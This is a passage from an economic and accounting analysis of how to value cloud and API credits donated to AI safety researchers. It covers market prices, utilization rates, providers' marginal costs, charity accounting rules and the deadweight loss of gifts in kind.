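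The links don't help a group studying a model that fits on one GPU, but a group training a model across several machines needs them because the GPUs constantly exchange results and would otherwise spend much of their time waiting. For the second group, AWS's list price of $6.88 is 12 percent above what a specialist charges, so the price correction is small.

Interruptible machines also look cheaper than they are, because when the provider takes one back, the job stops and the researcher loses any work since the last save. IntuitionLabs suggests dividing the price by the share of time the machine does useful work. If interruptions reduce that share to 70 percent, CoreWeave's effective price rises from $2.46 to $3.52. This is still well below the $6.16 CoreWeave charges for a guaranteed machine, but no cheaper than a single GPU from RunPod.

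Other charges can widen the gap between the large clouds and the specialists. AWS charges $0.09 per gigabyte to send data out to the internet, after a small free allowance. Sending out 20 gigabytes an hour adds $1.80, which raises the hourly cost of a job from $6.88 to $8.68. Crusoe charges nothing for data transfer, so its cost stays at $3.90, which is 45 percent of the AWS cost instead of 57 percent.

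Vast.ai's lowest offer in September 2026 was $1.33 an hour, less than a fifth of AWS's list price. Its GPUs belong to more than 40 independent data centres, and reliability and network quality vary by host. Such an offer may be fine for a short test on a public model. A group handling confidential data, or working with a model that a developer shared in confidence, has good reason to pay more for a provider whose security it can check.

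An advertised price is also weak evidence of market price if nobody can rent at it. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that in early 2026 providers had no GPUs of any type left to rent without a commitment, and that existing customers would not give theirs up. A written quotation for the right dates is better evidence.

The ratio of market price to list price can change a lot within a year, so an analyst should not reuse an old one. SemiAnalysis found that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose almost 40 percent, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. GPU prices without a commitment rose only 1.7 percent over a recent 12-month period, according to CloudZero.

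An independent price index can help adjust an old quotation to the month in which a group used its credit. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes hourly indexes for the H100 and two other Nvidia chips, which combine prices from large clouds, specialists and marketplaces with surveys of contract prices. These indexes are less reliable for estimating what one small buyer would pay, because the average includes terms that the buyer could not get.

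### How much of their credit recipients use

No cloud provider or AI developer appears to have published a utilization rate for credits given to AI safety researchers. Programmes in other fields rarely publish one either. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public pages of ten programmes that give academics access to AI models or computing, including the researcher credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Seven reported no measure of use or results. Some published the number of awards, but this does not show how many recipients ran an experiment.

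American government programmes publish more about their design than about their use:

- *NIH Commons Credits pilot.* The US National Institutes of Health, or NIH (2016), offered researchers with existing grants up to $6 million in cloud credits, in allotments of up to $50,000 or more, with three rounds of applications before summer 2017. No utilization rate for the pilot appears to be public.
- *NIH STRIDES.* This programme gives biomedical researchers access to discounts from commercial clouds. The National Science and Technology Council's *Lessons Learned from Federal Use of Cloud Computing to Support AI R&D* (2022) reports that it supports more than 2,700 institutions, but gives no rate of use.
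- *CloudBank.* The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds this service, which opens cloud accounts for researchers and tracks their spending. *Expanding IceCube GPU computing into the Clouds* (2021), by a team that used it for a physics project, describes a page with total spending, the remaining budget and the fraction spent.
- *NAIRR pilot.* The National AI Research Resource gives researchers computing from public centres and private companies. The San Diego Supercomputer Center, or SDSC (2024), announced that CloudBank would manage the credits that AWS and Microsoft had donated to it.

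CloudBank does not appear to have published a utilization rate for the donated NAIRR credits, though it presumably has the records to calculate one. That rate would be the closest available comparison for gifts to safety researchers.

The best-measured rates come from awards of free time on NSF supercomputers. Like a cloud credit, each award is a fixed amount of computing that the holder has to use within a fixed period. *XaaS* (2024), a paper on scientific computing, notes that the holder cannot use it to pay staff instead. *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (Simakov, White and colleagues, 2018) compared computing awarded with computing used for 13,226 awards between July 2011 and December 2016. The groups in the table overlap.

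| Awards | Number | Never used | Share of awarded computing used |
|---|---|---|---|
| All awards | 13,226 | 4,688 | 88.7% |
| Largest 1% | 133 | 0 | 97.0% |
| Research awards | 1,706 | 130 | 93.8% |
| Start-up awards | 5,447 | 1,552 | 67.3% |
| Teaching awards | 525 | 124 | 59.5% |
| Awards on Jetstream, a cloud system | 254 | 147 | 52.8% |
| Smallest quarter | 3,512 | 1,923 | 39.3% |

Recipients used almost nine-tenths of the computing even though they left more than a third of the awards untouched, because the large awards contain most of the computing and their holders used nearly all of it. An analyst adding up the computing that a programme delivered should weight each award by size, as the last column does. To learn what happened to a typical small grant, the analyst should also look at the number of awards never used.

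The number of untouched awards is partly a result of how Simakov and colleagues counted them. They treated each combination of a project and a machine as a separate award, so a project that had time on three machines but used only one adds two unused awards to the count. A few users also overspent their allocations, which raises the overall rate slightly. The Jetstream figure looks like the closest match for cloud credits, but cloud accounts first appeared in the NSF data in 2016, so it covers a new system that few researchers knew.

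A credit can also run out without much research taking place. *Evaluating virtual hosted desktops for graphics-intensive astronomy* (2018) discusses Nectar, a free cloud for Australian researchers, and reports that on many services of this kind, actual use can be as low as 10 percent even when nearly all the capacity is claimed. Researchers reserve machines and leave them idle because they are not billed. On a commercial cloud, an idle machine continues to consume credit. If the nonprofit in the worked case had left half its GPUs idle while they consumed credit, its utilization rate would still be 60 percent.

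### Why credit goes unspent

Large credits are hard to use up. To spend the whole credit in the worked case, the nonprofit would have to run an average of 28.5 GPUs continuously for 12 months. The 2024 survey cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* found that a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time. A group that continued to work at that scale would use 35,000 GPU-hours in a year, or 14 percent of the credit. To use the rest, it would need bigger experiments and people to design them.

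Setup also takes time. The National Science and Technology Council found that understaffed programme offices delayed account activation, and *Expanding IceCube GPU computing into the Clouds* describes opening a cloud account inside an institution as surprisingly complicated for accounting and legal reasons. Lavinda, who runs a university research team, won free access to an AI model for 25 people and asked the university for permission to use it. Eighteen days later, the only reply was an automatic receipt. One case cannot show how common such delays are, but 18 days is already 5 percent of a one-year award. If the nonprofit in the worked case lost four months, it would need to run an average of 43 GPUs continuously to spend the credit in the remaining eight months.

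Providers also limit how many GPUs each account may rent. A limit of 16 GPUs would cap the nonprofit at 140,000 GPU-hours over the year, or 56 percent of its credit. Even a well-funded group can fail to get the machines it wants. *Usability Evaluation of Cloud for HPC Applications* (Sochat, Milroy and colleagues, 2025) describes a team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that budgeted $49,000 for each of the three large clouds and looked for 256 GPUs to run together. None of the clouds could supply a recent model in that quantity, so the team used chips three generations old.

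Staff time is often the scarcest resource. A credit pays for machines, but not for the people who install the software, move the data and fix failed runs. *XaaS* points out that research groups must supply this labour themselves. A safety group that receives $1,000,000 in credit and no cash may have nobody free to use it.

Researchers can also be too cautious with a metered service. *Development of a High Throughput Cloud-Based Data Pipeline for 21 cm Cosmology* (2020) reports that new users hesitated to spend money on cloud computing and apologized when a run failed. Some of this caution is rational. *Cloud-based large-scale curation of medical imaging data using AI segmentation* explains that commercial clouds offered no way to stop all spending at a fixed budget, and that their warnings could arrive late. A group that would have to pay for any overrun has good reason to stop before its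 credit reaches zero.

Any credit still unspent at its expiry date because of these delays is lost. All of Us, an American health research programme, introduced a 365-day limit on the free credits it gives researchers for analysing its data. Researchers who had opened accounts by February 18, 2025 lost whatever credit remained a year later. The programme may also delete a researcher's stored files once the credit expires, so a group that can't pay to continue can lose earlier work as well as its unspent credit.

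### "Up to" in an announcement

An offer of "up to" a certain sum states only a maximum. The programme might receive too few good applications, make smaller awards or close early, and still meet its commitment. The £5 million in AWS credits for the Alignment Project is a maximum, as was the $6 million in the NIH pilot.

In 2023, Ofcom found that AWS offered start-ups up to $100,000 in credits, Microsoft up to $150,000 and Google up to $200,000 over two years. Multiplying one of these maximums by the number of recipients gives the most that provider could have awarded, and the actual total may be much lower.

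The utilization rate applies to the credit a programme awards, so an analyst needs to find that amount before making the two corrections. If a company announces up to $5,000,000 in credits, awards $3,000,000, and recipients spend 60 percent of the award, they use credit with a face value of $1,800,000. At the ratio of market price to list price in the worked case, that computing is worth $1,125,000, less than a quarter of the announced figure.

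### A range for AI safety grants

Without direct data, 40 to 90 percent is a defensible range for the share of awarded credit that AI safety researchers spend. The bottom of the range matches the rate for the smallest quarter of NSF awards, and the top is slightly below the rate for the NSF's research awards. A central estimate of about 65 percent would be close to the rate for start-up awards, which, like many safety grants, are small and go to people trying out a new resource.

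The true rate for safety researchers could be higher, because AI experiments use a lot of computing and many safety researchers already have the skills to run them. It could also be lower, because some credits come with no money for staff and expire after a year. Large awards that follow a detailed review of the proposed experiments belong near the top of the range, and small awards with a short application form belong near the bottom. A total for the whole field should use a rate closer to the one for large awards, since they account for most of the credit.

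Applied to the worked case before anyone knows how much the nonprofit will use, the range gives the following values.

| Utilization rate | GPU-hours used | Value at $2.50 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100,000 | $250,000 |
| 60% (the worked case) | 150,000 | $375,000 |
| 65% | 162,500 | $406,250 |
| 90% | 225,000 | $562,500 |

If an accountant has already marked the credit down for its expiry date, multiplying that lower figure by the utilization rate would count part of that loss twice. It is safer to multiply the ordinary market price of a GPU-hour by the hours the group is likely to use.

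## What the credit costs the provider

The nonprofit in the worked case used 150,000 GPU-hours, worth $375,000 at the market price. Supplying them may have cost the provider far less. Its marginal cost is what it loses by honouring the credit, and that depends mainly on how the machines would otherwise have been used.

### Idle machines and full ones

The provider has already bought its GPUs and data centre, and those costs stay the same whether or not the nonprofit runs its experiments. If the GPUs would otherwise have been idle, the credit costs the provider only the extra electricity, cooling, wear and support. If these come to $0.20 an hour, the 150,000 hours cost the provider $30,000, or 3 percent of the credit's face value.

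If the machines are full, the provider has to turn away customers who would have paid $2.50 an hour. Running the GPU costs $0.20 an hour whoever uses it, so the provider loses the full $2.50, or $375,000 over the 150,000 hours. The loss would be $600,000 if those customers would have paid the list price of $4.00. It would be smaller if they waited a week and bought the time then.

The 100,000 hours that the nonprofit never used would normally cost the provider nothing, because it could rent those machines to someone else. But if the provider had reserved GPUs for all 250,000 hours while other customers were waiting, it would have lost $2.50 of revenue on each unused hour and saved $0.20 in running costs. This would add $230,000, bringing the provider's total cost to $605,000.

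Support usually costs the provider little, since AWS's promotional credit does not cover most of its premium support plans. Staff also spend time reviewing applications, but that cost does not rise with the hours a recipient uses.

### What a GPU-hour costs to produce

A figure like $0.20 can be checked against the costs of running a server. *The True Cost of GPU Ownership*, a guide from CloudRift, which sells GPU computing, itemizes the hourly cost of a server with eight H100s. The table's last column adds a judgment about which costs the provider would avoid by leaving the server idle.

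| Cost | Server, per hour | Per GPU-hour | Avoidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $1.78 | $0.22 | Mostly |
| Spare parts | $1.10 | $0.14 | Partly |
| Depreciation | $5.48 | $0.69 | No |
| Cost of capital | $3.16 | $0.40 | No |
| Data centre space | $2.58 | $0.32 | No |
| Network, on-site help, insurance | $1.16 | $0.15 | Mostly not |
| Total | $15.26 | $1.91 | |

Depreciation spreads the purchase price over the machine's life, and the cost of capital is the return the owner could have earned on the same money elsewhere. Together they make up more than half the total cost, while electricity makes up only 12 percent.

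Other estimates of the electricity cost are lower. Lyceum, another computing company, cites Nvidia's maximum rating of 10.2 kilowatts for Nvidia's own eight-GPU H100 server, or about 1.3 kilowatts per GPU. The research group Epoch AI assumes that an AI data centre uses 14 percent more power than its computing equipment, mostly for cooling, and that American operators pay 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. Together, these figures put electricity at $0.12 per GPU-hour. Lyceum also cites an estimate from the server maker Lenovo that works out at $0.11 and assumes a higher electricity price but a lower power draw.

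An idle server still draws some power, so leaving it unused saves only part of the electricity bill. But hard use also wears out parts. An avoidable cost of $0.20 an hour is therefore plausible, and perhaps a little high for a large provider with cheap electricity.

The fixed costs are harder to estimate because they depend on how long the hardware lasts. IntuitionLabs puts the price of an eight-GPU H100 server at $250,000 to $320,000 in August 2026. At the midpoint of $285,000, each GPU and its share of the server cost $35,625. If the GPU runs continuously, that is $1.36 an hour over three years, $0.81 over five and $0.58 over seven, before any return on capital.

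Epoch AI's cost estimate for a data centre with a gigawatt of newer Nvidia equipment also depends on how long the equipment lasts. In its main case the site costs about $8.5 billion a year, but this rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Epoch's inputs imply an electricity bill of about $590 million a year, or 7 percent of the main-case total.

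Recent experience supports the longer estimates of chip life. CloudZero reports that Microsoft's cloud rented out Nvidia's older V100 chip for about seven and a half years. In August 2026 the head of CoreWeave said his company had contracts running to 2029 for A100 chips bought in 2020. Hardware that earns revenue for nine years costs its owner much less per hour than a five-year depreciation schedule suggests. It also has a higher opportunity cost late in its life, because customers still want to rent it.

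### Credits that add to planned capacity

A single credit has almost no effect on how many machines a large provider buys. The 150,000 hours in the worked case equal 17 GPUs running for a year. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2026 that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). At that rate, Amazon installs 17 chips in about four minutes.

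A programme that gives away credit every year, however, eventually leads the provider to buy more machines, because planners who forecast demand from past use include the hours that credit holders consumed. The cost of each donated hour therefore includes the hardware, the building and the return on capital. At CloudRift's total of $1.91 an hour, the nonprofit's 150,000 hours cost about $286,000.

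That total assumes that somebody uses the server every hour of the year. If a provider needs ten hours of capacity for every seven that its customers use, the fixed costs per hour used rise and the total becomes $2.63. The same credit then costs the provider about $394,000, slightly more than its market value. A provider would not keep building at that price for long, but a credit can be expensive to honour even for a provider with idle machines most nights, if it bought some of those machines to serve credit holders.

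### Were the machines full in late 2026?

The three largest cloud providers have all told investors that they are short of capacity. In July 2026, Jassy said Amazon could not meet all of that year's demand and expected the same in 2027, according to CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings*. *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026) reported that by October customers had booked AWS's capacity for the rest of the year and most of the next. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said on October 28 that demand still exceeded supply, according to *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026). Google also said it was supply constrained.

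Cloud providers' results support what their executives say about strong demand, though executives who are spending record sums on data centres have a reason to stress it. *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026) shows that in the third quarter of 2026 revenue grew by 39 percent at AWS, 48 percent at Microsoft's Azure and 103 percent at Google Cloud. Each parent company also had more than $560 billion of signed contracts still to deliver, though the three define that backlog differently. A provider with customers waiting can easily sell the GPU time that a credit holder gives up.

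Rental prices suggest that the shortage is worst for the newest chips. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks posted prices at 75 providers and gives the medians for GPUs rented without a commitment.

| Generation | October 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Released in 2024 or later | $2.12 | $5.45 |
| Released 2020 to 2023, including the H100 | $1.35 | $1.60 |
| Older | $1.77 | $1.06 |

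The mix of listings changes from month to month, so part of each price change may come from different chips or providers entering the data. The fall in the price of the oldest group still makes it more likely that some of those machines are idle. But at $1.06 an hour they rent for several times their likely running cost, which would be odd if owners had many idle.

Even during a shortage, some donated hours may not replace a sale, because demand varies by region and time of day and the provider can decide which machines credit holders may use. If it serves them last, they mostly receive hours that nobody else wanted. The credit then costs the provider little to honour, but the recipient may struggle to use it.

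Interruptible machines are an intermediate case. The provider can take one back when a better-paying customer arrives, so a donated job on one displaces at most a customer paying the interruptible rate. At CoreWeave, that rate was 40 percent of the price of a guaranteed machine.

### API credits

When an AI developer gives away model calls, its cost also depends on whether the machines are idle or full, but it often rents those machines from a cloud company. Herrera reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses it. Under a contract like this, an extra call on a spare machine costs the developer almost nothing, because it owes the rent either way and the cloud company pays for the electricity.

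If the machines are busy, a donated call takes capacity from a paying customer or from the developer's own research. Feedbagel's *AI Compute Scarcity Emerges as GPU Rental Prices Surge 48%* quotes OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, on the "very tough trades" the company was making over projects it lacked the computing power to pursue. A donated call could therefore delay an experiment, and that delay has no market price. A developer that prioritizes its own research presumably values that research at least as much as the sales it could have made with the same machines.

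Outsiders often estimate what API credits cost a developer from its profit margin, the share of revenue left after costs. The test run of 10,000 questions to Claude Fable 5.2 uses $280 of credit at list price. Three margins for Anthropic in 2026 imply very different costs for the run.

| Margin | Costs counted | Implied cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 11%, adjusted operating margin | Most of the company's running costs | $249 |
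| 44%, estimated gross margin | Delivering the product to customers | $157 |
| Over 70%, estimated margin on serving models | Computing that answers requests | Under $84 |

The first margin, for the third quarter, comes from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's filing for its stock market listing. Before the filing became public, PitchBook (2026) estimated the second from data on computing. The third is a SemiAnalysis figure cited in an investment memo from Galileo Research (2026). According to the memo, the margin climbed from 38 percent while Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $44 billion. At 38 percent, the same run would have cost the provider $174, so an estimate a few months old can be wrong by half.

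Anthropic's filing gives a rough check on these estimates. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), the company had revenue of $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, so the $8.945 billion expense was 55 percent of revenue. At that share, the test run would cost the provider $154. This figure probably overstates the cost of answering customers, because developers also need computing to train new models.

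### Why an average margin is a poor guide

The costs in that table are derived from margins, which average a company's costs over all its sales, so none of them is the marginal cost of the run. Most of the company's costs would be the same if the researcher had never sent the 10,000 questions. The table therefore overstates what the developer gives up when the run uses machines that would otherwise be idle. If electricity were 7 percent of the cost of serving, as in Epoch AI's model data centre, a developer that owned its machines would spend roughly $6 to $11 on such a run. If the machines were fully booked, the table would understate the loss, because a customer would have paid up to $280 for the same calls.

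A provider's average cost per dollar of sales can greatly overstate what donated credit costs it. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites reported 2025 figures for OpenAI of $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs, or $2.60 of cost for every dollar of sales. At that rate, a researcher who spends $1,000 of free API credit would cost OpenAI $2,600. But OpenAI would have spent most of the $34 billion anyway, on research, salaries and computing it had already arranged to buy.

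Subtracting a cloud provider's operating margin from the list price of a credit can give a misleading estimate of what the credit cost the provider. Few large customers pay list price, and the margin is averaged over storage, databases and everything else the provider sells. AWS, for example, had an operating margin of 38.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Taking that off the $600,000 that the nonprofit used at list price gives a cost of $368,000, which is close to the $375,000 in lost sales on full machines only by coincidence.

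An estimate based on the average margin can also fall when the true cost rises. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports a margin of 36.2 percent at Google Cloud, up from 23.7 percent a year earlier. Applying these margins to $600,000 of used credit would show its cost falling from $458,000 to $383,000. But Google Cloud's revenue doubled that year and the division ran short of capacity, so a donated hour was more likely to displace a sale, and the true cost of honouring a credit probably rose.

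### What the donor's accounts and tax return show

A company that gives away an asset reports two figures in its accounts, and neither has to match the company's marginal cost. In an example from PwC, a donor gives away property worth $300,000 that has a carrying amount (its value in the donor's books) of $100,000. The donor records a contribution expense of $300,000 and a gain of $200,000, so its profit falls by $100,000, just as it would if the donor had sold the property for $300,000 and given away the cash.

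This rule does not fit computing well because the provider still owns its machines after the nonprofit has finished with them. If the provider followed the example, it would record an expense of $375,000 for the 150,000 hours. It would also record a gain of $345,000, which is that expense minus its running costs of $30,000, so its profit would be $30,000 lower. It would make the same entries if the machines had been full, since companies do not record sales they failed to make. A reader of the accounts would see a gift of $375,000 and a $30,000 reduction in profit, but could not tell whether the provider had turned customers away.

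The provider could also treat the credit as a discount, recording no revenue for the donated hours and counting the electricity among its general running costs. Accounting practice seems to vary. When Ofcom used its legal powers to collect revenue figures from 11 cloud companies, some of the data left out free-credit discounts and so differed from the amounts on customers' bills.

US tax law is stricter about what counts as a gift. Treasury regulations allow no charitable deduction for the value of donated services, and section 170(f)(3) of the tax code generally allows none for letting a charity use property that the donor keeps. In the regulations' example, the owner of a ten-storey office building lets a charity use the top floor rent free for a year and cannot deduct the rent. A provider that lends GPU time and keeps the GPUs is in much the same position, whether the tax authorities treat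 the gift as a service or as the use of property.

The provider can deduct its electricity, wages and depreciation as ordinary business expenses with or without the gift. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent, the $30,000 it spends on idle machines costs it $23,700 after tax. If it could also deduct the $375,000 fair value, it would save a further $78,750 and make a profit by giving away hours that would otherwise have gone unsold.

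A provider that gives cash, so that researchers can buy computing where they like, can deduct the gift within limits. Under rules that took effect in 2026, a company can deduct only the part of its charitable gifts that exceeds 1 percent of its taxable income, up to a ceiling of 10 percent. Separate rules for gifts of hardware generally limit the deduction for a company's own inventory to its cost, with some exceptions for research equipment.

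### Estimating the cost from outside

One objection to using marginal cost is that outsiders cannot observe it. Providers do not publish how many of their GPUs stand idle, and company-wide statements reveal little about one type of chip in one region on a particular night. Even the provider may not know whether a customer who found no free machine gave up or came back the next day.

An outsider can still set bounds. Electricity prices and power ratings are public, which gives a floor, and rental prices give a reasonable ceiling unless the provider reserved machines or turned away customers who would have paid more. The remaining unknown is the displaced share, meaning the fraction of donated hours that a paying customer would otherwise have bought:

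cost per hour = running cost + displaced share × (market price − running cost)

In the worked case the running cost is $0.20 and the market price is $2.50.

| Displaced share | Cost per hour | Cost of 150,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.20 | $30,000 |
| 25% | $0.78 | $116,250 |
| 50% | $1.35 | $202,500 |
| 75% | $1.93 | $288,750 |
| 100% | $2.50 | $375,000 |

These are costs before the provider counts any later sales that the credit helps it win.

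The upper bound is more than twelve times the lower, so the bounds don't give a precise total, but they are often enough to make a decision. For example, the provider gave up more than a company that donated $100,000 in cash if the displaced share was above about 20 percent. For the newest GPUs at a large cloud in late 2026, with customers queuing for capacity, a share of at least half seems likely, so the provider probably gave up more. For older chips, or for jobs that ran only when nobody else wanted the machines, it could easily have given up less.

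The range of possible costs is wider for API credits because the minimum cost is so low. The $280 test run might cost a developer less than $10 on spare machines and the full $280 on busy ones. A developer could narrow this range considerably by stating whether researchers' calls wait behind those of paying customers.

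## What the credit is worth to the recipient

A credit's value to a nonprofit depends on what the nonprofit would have done without it, and UK charities already have to make an estimate of this kind for their accounts. The provider's cost doesn't reflect this value, because a GPU-hour costs the provider the same whether the nonprofit spends it on its most important experiment or on repeating an old one to be safe.

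### The UK rule for donated services

UK charities that prepare accounts under the national standard FRS 102 follow a statement of recommended practice (SORP) from the country's charity regulators. The current version, the Charities SORP-Making Body's *Charities SORP 2026* (2025), took effect on January 1, 2026. Under paragraphs 6.14 to 6.17, a charity records facilities and services donated for its own use at their value to the charity, which is the price it estimates it would have paid on the open market for something equally useful. This value can be lower than the market price but never higher. If the charity would not have bought the facility or service, the value is normally zero.

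A charity may value a donation below its market price because the donor gave a premium service and the charity would have paid only for a standard one. This could easily happen with computing. Suppose a donor provides GPUs in a cluster with fast links, which rents for $6.16 per GPU-hour. If the charity's model fits on a single GPU that it could rent for $3.99 per hour, it would record $3.99. Similarly, a researcher might use $280 of API credit to put 10,000 questions to a leading model. If the researcher would otherwise have used an open-weight model that worked equally well for $40, the credit is worth $40 to the charity.

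RSM's *Income recognition*, in which the accounting firm answers questions about a draft of the SORP, applies the same principle to quantity. A charity given a larger office than it needs records only the space it needs and would have paid for.

The nonprofit in the worked case also received more than it would have bought. Before the credit arrived, it had budgeted $200,000 for computing, enough for 80,000 GPU-hours at the market price of $2.50 an hour. It would have spent any further cash on salaries. If its accountant applies the UK rule hour by hour, the nonprofit records $200,000 for those 80,000 hours and nothing for the other 70,000 it used or the 100,000 it let expire.

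An accountant could object that the nil rule covers only a service the charity would not have bought at all, and this nonprofit would have bought some GPU time. On that reading, all 150,000 hours might count as one service worth up to $375,000. RSM's answer about the office suggests otherwise, because that charity would also have rented some space and still leaves out the surplus. The nonprofit would also struggle to show that it would have paid more than the $200,000 in its budget.

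### If the credit counted as goods

A different rule applies to donated goods. Under paragraph 6.10, a charity records them at fair value, usually the open-market price of an identical or comparable item, even if it wouldn't have bought them. If the nonprofit treated its computing as goods, it would record $375,000 for the hours it used, or up to $625,000 if it recorded the whole credit on receipt.

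Fair value under the SORP can still be lower than the ordinary market price. If the donor's terms prevent a sale, the charity takes into account what it would cost to remove that restriction. In US practice, by contrast, a donor's ban on resale does not by itself lower the value. For goods it will pass on to beneficiaries, a UK charity may also need to consider whether they expire soon or whether a cheaper substitute is available.

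A cloud credit is better treated as a service than as a good, because the provider keeps the machines and delivers the computing over time. The rule for goods would suit a donated server, which the nonprofit would own and could use for years.

### The Canadian purchase test

Canadian rules contain a similar test, but it decides whether an organization may record the gift and not what price to use. According to IAS Plus' *Section 4410*, a summary of the current standard, a Canadian nonprofit need not record donated materials or services at all. If it chooses to, it should record only those that meet three conditions:

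- it can reasonably estimate their fair value
- it uses them in the normal course of its operations
- it would otherwise have bought them.

The accounting firm BDO adds that the organization must then measure the gift at fair value. In the worked case, a Canadian nonprofit could therefore record nothing, or it could record $200,000 if it applied the purchase test to each hour of computing, or $375,000 if it treated all the computing it used as one gift.

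An example from Canada's Accounting Standards Board shows that an organization can pass the test without needing the gift immediately. In its *Contributions* (2023), a proposal the board later decided to redraft, a grocer gives a shelter canned goods worth $18,000. The shelter's food bank is already well stocked, but the shelter records the full $18,000 because it would otherwise have had to buy such goods to do its work. A research group could make the same argument about computing it will need in a few months, provided the credit does not expire first.

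IAS Plus' *Contributions* reports that in 2021 the board's advisers called the test potentially subjective and advised the board to reconsider it. AcSB's project page, *Contributions*, shows that in 2024 the board asked its staff to find out whether the conditions met the sector's needs. In November 2026 the board issued a new draft standard to replace Section 4410, with comments due by March 31, 2027, according to CPA Ontario's *Accounting Standards for Non-Profit Organizations (ASNPO)*.

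A charity in either country needs a market price that applies to a buyer like itself. CFI's *Items involving in-kind contributions*, from a Canadian funder of research equipment, suggests a practical way to find one. The institution asks the supplier what it would normally have charged it, after the usual and educational discounts but before any discount that is part of the gift. If the provider in the worked case answered $3.20 and a rival sold equivalent hours for $2.50, the rival's price would be the better guide to what the nonprofit would have paid.

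### From the accounts to cash-equivalent value

The UK figure of $200,000 leaves out 70,000 hours that the nonprofit chose to use. Those hours were worth something to the nonprofit, though less than $2.50 each. Cash-equivalent value, the amount of cash that would be just as good for the recipient, includes them.

Suppose the nonprofit ranks every GPU-hour it could use from most to least valuable. The first hours go to experiments essential to a project, and the nonprofit might pay $20 an hour for them. Later hours go to larger versions of the same experiments, then to repeat runs that make a result slightly more certain. The nonprofit's demand curve shows the most it would pay for each successive hour, so it slopes downward.

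At a market price of $2.50 an hour, the nonprofit buys 80,000 hours, after which another hour is worth less to it than the price. When the hours are free, it uses 150,000, after which another hour is worth nothing to it. If the value of the extra 70,000 hours falls steadily from $2.00 to zero, they are worth an average of $1.00 each.

| GPU-hours | Use | Cash-equivalent value per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
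| First 80,000 | Experiments it would have paid for | $2.50 | $200,000 |
| Next 70,000 | Larger and repeat runs | $1.00 on average | $70,000 |
| Last 100,000 | None; the credit expired | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | | $270,000 |

The first 80,000 hours count at $2.50 each, even though the nonprofit would have paid $20 for some of them. It could have bought those hours for $2.50 each without the credit, so the credit saved it only $2.50 an hour.

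Comparing the credit with a $270,000 cash gift confirms the total. With the credit, the nonprofit gets 150,000 GPU-hours and can move its $200,000 computing budget to salaries. With the cash, it would use its own budget to buy 80,000 GPU-hours and spend the whole gift on salaries. It would have $70,000 more for staff than with the credit, but 70,000 fewer GPU-hours, which it values at $70,000, so the two gifts leave it equally well off.

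The same reasoning supports Smeeding's rule that a gift in kind is generally worth no more to the recipient than its market value. The nonprofit could have bought the same 150,000 hours with $375,000 in cash. It would have preferred to spend some of that money on staff, so the cash would have left it better off than the credit. A group that would have bought all 150,000 hours anyway would value the credit at the full $375,000.

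Waldfogel (1993) argued in *The Deadweight Loss of Christmas* that someone who spends $10 on a holiday present can normally do no better than choose what the recipient would have bought with the money. If the recipient values the present at only $7, the remaining $3 is a deadweight loss, meaning value that nobody gets.

A donated cloud credit can be worth more to the recipient than it costs the provider, even when the recipient values it well below its market price. Someone who gives a sweater has usually paid a shop for it, but a provider with idle machines might spend only $30,000 to supply computing that the nonprofit values at $270,000. If the machines were full and the provider lost $375,000 in sales, the gift would cost $105,000 more than it was worth to the nonprofit, and cash would be more efficient.

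### How much value restricted gifts lose

Waldfogel tested the argument on students at Yale. A group of 86 students estimated in January 1993 that friends and family had spent an average of $438 on their holiday gifts. Ignoring sentimental value, the students would have been willing to pay an average of $313 for the same things. In March, another 58 students said how much cash would be just as good as each gift. They valued gifts that had cost an estimated $509 at $462.

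People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so Waldfogel treated the two surveys as bounds. He estimated that giving presents destroys between 10 percent and a third of their value. The loss depended on who chose the gift. In the second survey, noncash gifts from friends were worth 99 percent of their estimated price on average, but those from grandparents were worth only 63 percent. This suggests that a provider that knows what experiments a group plans can choose a more useful credit than one that gives every applicant the same package.

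Other economists got different results. *Gift-giving and deadweight loss* (Principe and Eisenhauer, 2009) describes a 1996 survey in which Solnick and Hemenway asked students and staff at Harvard and members of the public how much money would make them "equally happy". Recipients valued gifts at more than twice their cost. Waldfogel replied that the survey covered only three gifts per person, so people may have picked their favourites, and that some had probably included sentimental value. Ruffle and Tykocinski later found that the word "happy" raised people's answers.

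List and Shogren held an experimental auction in which they offered 36 students money for their gifts. The students valued the gifts at more than they had cost. This result is harder to attribute to the wording of a question because it is based on what the students did, but the sample was small.

Principe and Eisenhauer then addressed a weakness in the earlier surveys, which had relied on recipients to guess what each gift cost. In January 2008, they asked 105 students in New York State to value 476 Christmas gifts and then find out the real prices from shops, websites, receipts or the givers. The guesses were accurate on average, and the students still valued the gifts at less than their prices.

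| Study | Participants | Value per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Waldfogel, first survey | 86 students | $0.66 |
| Waldfogel, second survey | 58 students | $0.87 |
| Solnick and Hemenway, 1996 | Harvard students and staff, and the public | $2.14 |
| List and Shogren, 1998 | 36 students | $1.21 to $1.35 |
| Waldfogel, 2002 | Students at four universities | $0.94 |
| Principe and Eisenhauer, gifts other than cash and gift cards | 105 students | $0.93 |
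| Principe and Eisenhauer, gift cards | The same students | $0.86 |

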